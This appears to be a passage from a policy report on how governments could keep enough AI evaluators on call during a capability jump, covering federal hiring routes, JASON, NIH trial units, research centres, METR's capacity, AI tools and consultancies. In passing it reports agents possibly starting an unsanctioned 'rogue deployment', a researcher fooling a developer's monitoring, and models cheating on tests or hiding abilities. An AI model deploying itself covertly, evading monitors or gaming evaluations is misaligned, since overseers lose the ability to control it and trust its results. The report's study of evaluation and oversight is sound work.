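A US agency can get one academic's judgement without a research contract. Federal hiring rules let it appoint a faculty member with special qualifications to a scientific or analytical post for up to 130 working days a year, without the usual competition. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets a university lend an employee to the agency. Federal research centres and some nonprofits can do the same, but for-profit companies cannot.

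| | Faculty appointment | Loan under the Personnel Act | Contract with the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes | One faculty member | One established employee, but not a student research assistant | A team, with its students, software and equipment |
| For how long | Up to 130 working days a year | Up to two years, with a possible extension of two more | As the contract provides |
| Who pays | The agency | The agency and the university agree on a split | The agency pays the university, including overheads |
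| What they can do | Serve as a federal employee | Work inside the agency, under federal ethics rules | Test and advise, while officials decide |

The 130-day limit is generous for crisis work. A professor who took part in two three-day drills and one ten-day activation would use only 16 days. Because hiring takes months, the agency would have to complete the appointment and clearance in advance, then call the professor in for occasional days.

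A loan suits someone who can leave the university for a year. It could be an especially good way to prepare, because a biologist who has spent a year at CAISI will know the staff, the tools and the way officials ask questions. Once back at the university, the biologist could take a faculty appointment and remain on call.

Neither route brings in the whole research group. If a professor's laboratory has spent three years building a test of whether models can design proteins, much of the practical knowledge is probably in the heads of two students and an engineer. A contract with the university can pay all of them, and they can work with equipment they know, but the agency loses some control because the university supervises the team. Checking the lattice papers required only individuals who could read and argue about them, so appointments would have been enough. Testing a claim that a model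 can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure would require a group with a laboratory.

### JASON and the risk of a single sponsor

The United States has kept academics on call for secret work for more than sixty years. JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who advise the government on technical questions. Many hold high-level clearances. The group chooses its own new members, and MITRE runs the contract so that agencies don't have to deal with each professor's university. JASON does most of its work in the summer, when members have few teaching duties. Agencies order studies on particular questions, including one on artificial intelligence that JASON completed for the Pentagon in 2017.

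Regular work keeps JASON ready. Members who see classified material every summer are much less likely to have their clearances lapse than experts who wait years for a call. They also get used to arguing with people from other fields. But JASON normally takes weeks or months over a study, so it is better evidence that a government can keep academics cleared and willing to help than that they can answer within days.

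JASON's sponsors have twice put it in danger. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its support after JASON refused to accept new members DARPA had picked, although another Pentagon office soon replaced it as sponsor. On 28 March 2019, the Pentagon told MITRE that it would not renew the JASON contract, which was due to expire a month later, because its needs had changed and the decision made economic sense. Other agencies also ordered their JASON studies through that contract, so the decision threatened studies the Pentagon wasn't paying for.

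The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, took over as sponsor for a time. Congress then used the defence authorisation act for 2020 to direct the Pentagon to keep seeking JASON's advice. The group survived because it had other customers as well as supporters in Congress. A new panel of AI experts would have neither at first. At least two agencies should therefore hold contracts with it from the start, each able to order work without the other. A sponsor should have to give a year's notice before leaving.

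A panel like this could be cheap. If a government cleared 12 cryptography professors and paid each of them $2,000 a day for five days of drills and briefings a year, the annual bill would be $120,000, about half the on-call fee assumed earlier for six evaluators. New Top Secret clearances would add a little over $60,000 upfront. The panel could tell the people testing a model whether a surprising result mattered, though it could not test a model by itself.

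### Vaccine trial units that work between emergencies

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps whole research groups ready. Its Vaccine and Treatment Evaluation Units, which date from 1962, run clinical trials at universities and other medical research centres around the country under multi-year agreements. In the 2010s these were framework contracts, under which NIH ordered individual trials. In December 2019, NIH switched to cooperative agreements, a type of grant in which the agency takes a substantial part in planning the work.

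Three months later, on 16 March 2020, the Seattle unit gave a volunteer the first dose of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome about nine weeks before. The trial started this quickly partly because NIH and Moderna were already working together on this type of vaccine, and partly because the unit already had a clinic, trained nurses and a team that knew how to report side effects. In 2009, the units had also begun testing vaccines against H1N1 swine flu within about two months of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic.

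The units stay ready between emergencies by running ordinary trials, such as those of influenza vaccines. They also avoid the problem of student labour, because their permanent nurses, doctors and data managers have jobs that don't depend on a thesis. An AI agency could do the same by giving a university group a five-year agreement to build and maintain difficult tests, which would require the group to put that work aside when the agency called. Academics would find this more attractive than pure standby, since they could publish most of their work in a normal year.

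The trial units have limits that an AI agency would share. They started a trial of 45 people quickly, but the later trials needed about 30,000 volunteers each, and in July 2020 NIH had to combine several of its clinical trial networks to run them. The units also depend on manufacturers for vaccines, much as evaluators depend on developers for models.

Losing funding is the more persistent threat. The 2019 agreements were for seven years, so they were due to end in late 2026, and a unit that loses its award will probably lose its trained staff within months. Officials looking for savings may want to cut a network that last ran an emergency trial years ago. A network that produces useful results every year is easier to defend, which is another reason to combine standby with ordinary research.

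### Federal research centres as assessors

FFRDCs avoid several of the problems that universities have. Their staff are permanent, many already hold clearances, and they have buildings for classified work. In an October 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposed appointing some FFRDCs as assessors under Executive Order 14409 to check how the NSA's director sets and applies the classified standard.

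Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have existing relationships with the agencies that carry out the order. Liu models the arrangement on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. But cloud companies generally hire and pay their own assessors under FedRAMP, so Liu's version should be more independent.

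Financial independence from developers is the strongest part of the proposal. An FFRDC's agreement with its sponsor restricts outside work, so the centre doesn't need an AI company's fees or goodwill to survive. It can still have ties to developers, directly or through its parent institution. MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, belongs to OpenAI's research consortium, and the Software Engineering Institute wrote a paper with OpenAI in 2024 on evaluating language models' cybersecurity skills. Such links are much weaker than reliance on a developer for income, but the agency should still ask about them.

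The centres rely on the government instead, and often on one part of it. The Center for Communications and Computing does mathematical research for the NSA, which makes it perhaps the best qualified of the four to assess a claim about broken encryption. It is also an awkward choice to check the NSA's decisions, because if its mathematicians concluded that the director had set the threshold in the wrong place, they would be contradicting the sponsor that pays for most of their work. Sponsoring agreements run for up to five years, which gives a centre some protection, but JASON's experience in 2019 shows how quickly a sponsor can decide its needs have changed. For cyber models, the Defense Department could reduce the conflict by choosing a centre that another office sponsors and sending its findings to that office as well as to the NSA.

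Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is probably right for a 30-day review. In a shorter crisis, an existing contract helps only if it covers the work and the right people are free. Congress has also long capped the staff-years that the Defense Department can buy from its FFRDCs. A centre that sent ten people to an emergency might have to take them from another defence project, so the department should reserve some staff-years for activations.

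The centres' ability to get the best out of a frontier model is less certain. The Software Engineering Institute has a good record in emergencies. It set up a national centre for responding to computer attacks in 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet, and added a team for AI security incidents in 2023. But experience with network attacks differs from experience with elicitation, and the centres compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. Past projects can't settle the question, because the relevant models and methods change every few months.

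A government can test the centres' skill cheaply. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. The Defense Department could give an FFRDC the same model, an equivalent network and a similar computing budget, and ask for ten attempts. If the model's success rate under good elicitation is 30 per cent, a team as capable as UK AISI's would have only about a 3 per cent chance of failing all ten. A centre that failed every time would almost certainly need outside help before it could assess a new model.

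The government could get both cleared staff and expertise in frontier models by pairing federal research centres with universities and independent evaluators. An FFRDC could supply the secure building, computing and core of cleared staff that the others lack, while a frontier evaluator directed the elicitation and a professor judged the results. The evaluator and the professor would still need clearances for classified work, and uncleared colleagues could work only on the unclassified parts.

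## Whether the evaluators are too few to add capacity

A federal research centre or university group still needs frontier evaluators to direct the elicitation, and only a few small organisations independent of the developers can supply them. If those evaluators are already busy when a capability jump comes, a retainer may affect which government they help without increasing the total amount of testing.

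### Staff and money

METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a critical newsletter essay. METR's website names 25 technical and seven operations staff, and the organization also has leaders and policy staff. The technical list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist when he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. An agency that adds up old staff lists could easily count the same person twice.

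| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About 35 (September 2026) | About $71 million in commitments, raised in the six months to August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | – (it planned to place six people at OpenAI) | – |
| Transluce | – | – |
| SecureBio | – | – (its first NIST order was worth about $332,000) |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About $80 million a year |
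| CAISI | – | $10 million a year |

The table gives no total for the field because some figures are missing, each marked with a dash. UK AISI's headcount is dated, and its budget is estimated from AP's report that CAISI has about an eighth as much money. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, CAISI's budget could pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing. LawAI described CAISI and similar US government teams as typically small and overextended, whereas frontier developers employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security.

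METR has much more money than it had two years ago. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, its share of a $38 million project with RAND. The 2026 commitments are more than four times as large, or about $2 million per employee. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that would pay for METR's present staff for about four years. METR therefore seems to be limited more by staff than by money.

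### What five organisations could supply

A simple formula gives the number of evaluators each government could expect:

people per government = N × s × f ÷ c

N is the number of technical people at the organisations on retainer, s is the share with the right skill for this jump, f is the share who are free, and c is the number of customers who call at the same time and want separate work.

Suppose three governments sign retainers with the same five organisations, which have 20 technical people each, and a model then becomes much more capable in biology. If 30 per cent of the evaluators have the right skill and 40 per cent of those are free, the governments have 12 people to share, or four each (100 × 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ 3). These inputs are all assumptions, as are the ranges below, which change one input at a time.

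| Factor | Bad case | People per government | Good case | People per government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on retainer | 60 | 2.4 | 150 | 6 |
| Share with the right skill | 15% | 2 | 50% | 6.7 |
| Share who are free | 10% | 1 | 80% | 8 |
| Customers wanting separate work | Four, including the developer | 3 | One, because the governments share a finding | 12 |

The share of people who are free matters most, because it can change the result eightfold. It is also the factor a government can influence most directly, by paying people to drop other work. Hiring has less effect in this example, because each government would gain only two people even if the five organisations grew by half.

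The cheapest improvement is for the governments to commission one evaluation together. All 12 people could then work on it in two independent teams of six. If each government insisted on its own team of six, two governments would have a full team and the third would have nobody, even though there are four people per government on average.

The formula counts everyone a government could call, so it overstates the capacity a retainer would add. Some of those people would have tested a startling model anyway. If two of the four would have, the retainer adds two people's work, although officials may hear from the other two sooner.

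### When several customers call the same team

SecureBio has two customers that could need it at the same time. It is one of NIST's suppliers for chemical and biological testing, and Anthropic also uses it as an evaluator. If a Claude model's biology capabilities rose sharply, CAISI and Anthropic would probably both ask SecureBio to test it. NIST's agreement doesn't oblige SecureBio to accept a new order, so the government might not get its help.

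Even more organizations could call on METR in a crisis. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with UK AISI and the European AI Office, and lists itself as a member of NIST's AI consortium and a California cybersecurity task force. Each of these relationships gives someone a reason to expect METR's help, though none has been announced as a standby contract.

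A crisis in the autumn of 2026 would have come when METR was already busy. Between 22 September and 5 November, it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, a test of OpenAI's monitoring and its study of AI research at Anthropic. It also had six people inside Anthropic and was preparing to start at OpenAI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed on 20 November and has 11 contributors. If none of them was among the six at Anthropic, the paper and the work inside Anthropic together involved 17 people, or about half of METR. The contributors presumably didn't all work on the paper full time, so some could have moved to an emergency, but only by delaying work that others were expecting.

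Politicians also want the evaluators' time. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as one of three speakers due to address senators on 16 September. Two weeks later METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the same incident. An hour with senators is a reasonable use of an expert's time, but during the first three days of a crisis it could delay the team's work by much more than an hour. The evaluators should name someone outside the testing team to deal with legislators and reporters.

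Demand from developers is likely to grow as they carry out their pledge in the White House accord to use outside evaluators. If five developers each took six embedded evaluators, they would occupy all 30 people with the right skill in the example above. An embedded team is in the right place if its host's model causes the alarm. But if a rival's model causes it, the government would have to take the team away from one developer and persuade another to let it in.

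US agencies may also compete with one another for the same experts, as LawAI warned, so one agency in each country should place all the calls to evaluators. Allied governments could agree that the country where the developer is based commissions the first evaluation and shares the findings within hours.

### Whether METR is too small to be a check

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because METR has too few people. Anthropic employs thousands, and he thinks METR could not even record what the company is doing. He also guesses that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff evaluate models directly.

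That guess looks too low, since METR's November report had 11 contributors. But he is right about the mismatch in size, because six people can't follow everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do. Evaluators on retainer would have a narrower task, such as finding out whether one model can break into one kind of network. A small team can do that if it has the model and suitable tests. SE Gyges' objection becomes more serious when the first answer leads to several new questions, or when three governments want different questions answered in the same week.

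In 2024, people on METR's side of the debate thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle to outside evaluation than METR's capacity or expertise, although METR could not promise to be available at short notice for thorough evaluations of every leading developer's models. An Anthropic employee, however, doubted that any outside group could yet perform a strong audit.

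Events in 2026 have mostly supported METR's side. Once four developers had let METR test their internal models, it could reach conclusions it could not have reached from outside. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Broad access let METR state this without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic also disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring systems with modest effort.

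Better access makes a small team more productive, but it also gives the team more to do. METR's staff can now spend months inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither company had offered before 2026, and this leaves fewer of them free to help a government. Access is still likely to be the first obstacle in any one crisis, since even a large team can do little without the model. Across the whole field, however, staff numbers are becoming a tighter limit than access. METR's side also conceded in 2024 that it could not promise to come at short notice, which is the promise a retainer is meant to secure.

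### Whether a retainer brings in new people

A retainer adds capacity to the field if it lets an evaluator hire someone it could not otherwise afford who was not already doing similar work elsewhere. METR can already afford to hire. At $500,000 per employee, an on-call fee of $250,000 would pay for half an employee, so it would mainly give one government priority. That could be worth the money to that government, but if three governments bid for priority, they will pay more for the same people.

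If a university group has two research engineers and a grant about to end, the same fee might keep one or both of them in the field. A government that wants more evaluators should therefore spend more of its retainer money on small groups, even if it also pays METR for priority.

Steady income makes it easier to train people. A group with a six-month project needs staff who can contribute immediately, so it looks for experienced evaluators, who usually work for someone else. With three years of guaranteed fees, it could hire a virologist who has never tested a model and spend several months teaching them elicitation. This would help most with the rare combinations of skills that a crisis may require.

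The effect of hiring on the field depends on where the recruits come from. According to its progress report, METR recently hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. Hiring from PhD programmes probably added people to the field. The contractors already worked for METR, so the gain was at most their extra hours. When METR hired an economist formerly at OpenAI, the number of AI experts didn't change, but one more of them worked independently of the developers.

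Evaluators could also use retainer income to hire staff away from government institutes. A well-funded nonprofit can pay more than a US agency where the law caps salaries, and may offer more freedom to publish. Transluce's head of governance previously led the centre that became CAISI. One example doesn't show how common such moves are, but even a few departures would affect a small institute.

Suppose retainers pay for six new jobs. Two go to recent graduates, two to people from other evaluators and two to staff from CAISI. The organisations on retainer may report six new employees, but the field has gained only two. CAISI has lost two people who could have started work on a new model without a contract and could have questioned an outside evaluator's findings.

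The government could reduce this problem by paying for training places instead of general growth. For example, it might fund a biologist to spend six months at an evaluator and six months at CAISI, then remain on call. It could also tie part of the fee to the number of people the evaluator has brought into the field, not counting anyone who came from a government institute or another organisation on retainer. People could still change jobs, but the government would no longer pay evaluators a bonus for hiring its own staff.

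Money can also add capacity without adding evaluators. METR has publicly released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Three governments can run the same software and tests on the same day, but they can't all have the same person full time. Paying for shared tools may therefore achieve more than having three governments each pay for the same team's time.

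However, tests become too easy as models improve. METR measures models partly by how long the hardest tasks they can complete take people. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks eight times as long as they can today in about a year. A government that buys one set of tests and keeps it for a five-year contract will probably have no useful tests left when it activates the retainer.

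### How far AI tools widen the supply

AI agents can already carry out parts of an evaluation that used to take experts many hours. METR found that where progress is easy to verify, as in finding software vulnerabilities or rebuilding a program, agents at AI companies complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can do this even for programs that would take people weeks to recreate. Building a simulated network for a test is probably similar work, because a program can check most of the result.

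In the Hugging Face investigation, agents read far more transcripts than three people could have read in six days. But a program that runs a faulty test sixty times will repeat the fault each time. Configuration errors caused all four of Anthropic's incidents, so somebody has to check the setup.

Models are not yet good at designing new tests. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge them. Newsroom America reported that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing new tests is one of the main jobs a government would call outsiders to do, so the METR result suggests that AI could not yet replace them in that work.

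The way developers train models may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Finding out whether a new evaluation is good may take months of use, so models could improve more slowly at designing evaluations than at hacking. The evidence is still thin, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised by METR's results, said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

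METR also found agents significantly weaker at challenges that require strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary. Evaluators need judgement to decide which danger to look for first, and they have to anticipate how a model might hide an ability or cheat. A model may also favour its own output, so it should not be the only judge of an evaluation it designed.

Petri, a tool Anthropic developed, uses one model to put another through scripted situations and a third to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic gave it to a new nonprofit, Meridian Labs, in May 2026, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. A small group with such a tool can examine far more conversations than its staff could hold themselves. People still have to check a sample, because the scoring model can be wrong and the tested model can cheat. METR found cheating in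 some runs that had appeared to succeed on its longer tasks.

As a rough illustration, suppose six people spend ten days on an evaluation, or 60 person-days. They spend 40 of these writing code, running attempts and reading transcripts, and 20 choosing questions, designing tasks and judging the results. If AI made the first group of jobs ten times faster, those jobs would take four person-days and the whole evaluation 24, so the same people could do two and a half times as much work in the same time. Even if AI did those jobs instantly, the remaining 20 person-days would limit the gain to threefold.

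If these assumptions are roughly right, AI tools would let the four people available to each government do the work of ten, a much bigger gain than the five organisations could get by increasing their staff by half. But everyone would then depend even more on the few people who can design a good test and recognise a strange result, and many of the others could spend the crisis waiting for instructions from them.

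### Accenture, Booz Allen and other large firms

Large consultancies have far more staff than the specialist evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead red teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. If they do, Accenture's share would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's budget. Anthropic says many details of embedded evaluation are still unsettled.

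Accenture also sells help with using Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models and that the two companies would form a dedicated business group. Learning to use Claude in an insurance company doesn't teach someone to find a model's hidden abilities, so those staff should not be counted as evaluators. The partnership creates a conflict of interest, because a finding that led officials to restrict Claude could damage Accenture's business, while a bad finding about a rival's model could help it. Governments should be wary of using Accenture as the only evaluator of Claude or a rival's model.

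Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, already has contracts with defence and intelligence agencies and many employees with security clearances, so some of its staff could start classified work quickly. Its experience with government networks doesn't show that it can get a frontier model to perform at its best. An agency could test this by giving the firm the same trial as a federal research centre, using a model whose success rate on a simulated network is already known.

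A large headcount can mislead if few people have the right skill. Suppose a firm offers 1,000 cybersecurity staff, but only 1 per cent of them can evaluate a frontier model and only half of those are free. The firm can supply five people, fewer than half of the 12 available from the five specialist organisations in the earlier example.

The other 995 could still build and check isolated test networks, run the computers, staff secure rooms and read routine transcripts. If that freed enough specialists to raise the share available from 40 to 60 per cent, each government would have six people instead of four. Such support work seems a better use of a large firm than running the whole evaluation, at least until the firm has shown that it can.

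Large firms could also make the shortage worse by hiring the specialists. With $1 billion to spend, Accenture can offer METR's or UK AISI's best testers salaries that their employers might struggle to match. The testers would still evaluate models, but a government might have its retainer with an organisation they had left. The contract should name the key people, require the evaluator to report any departure within days and let the agency reduce the fee until a replacement has passed a drill.
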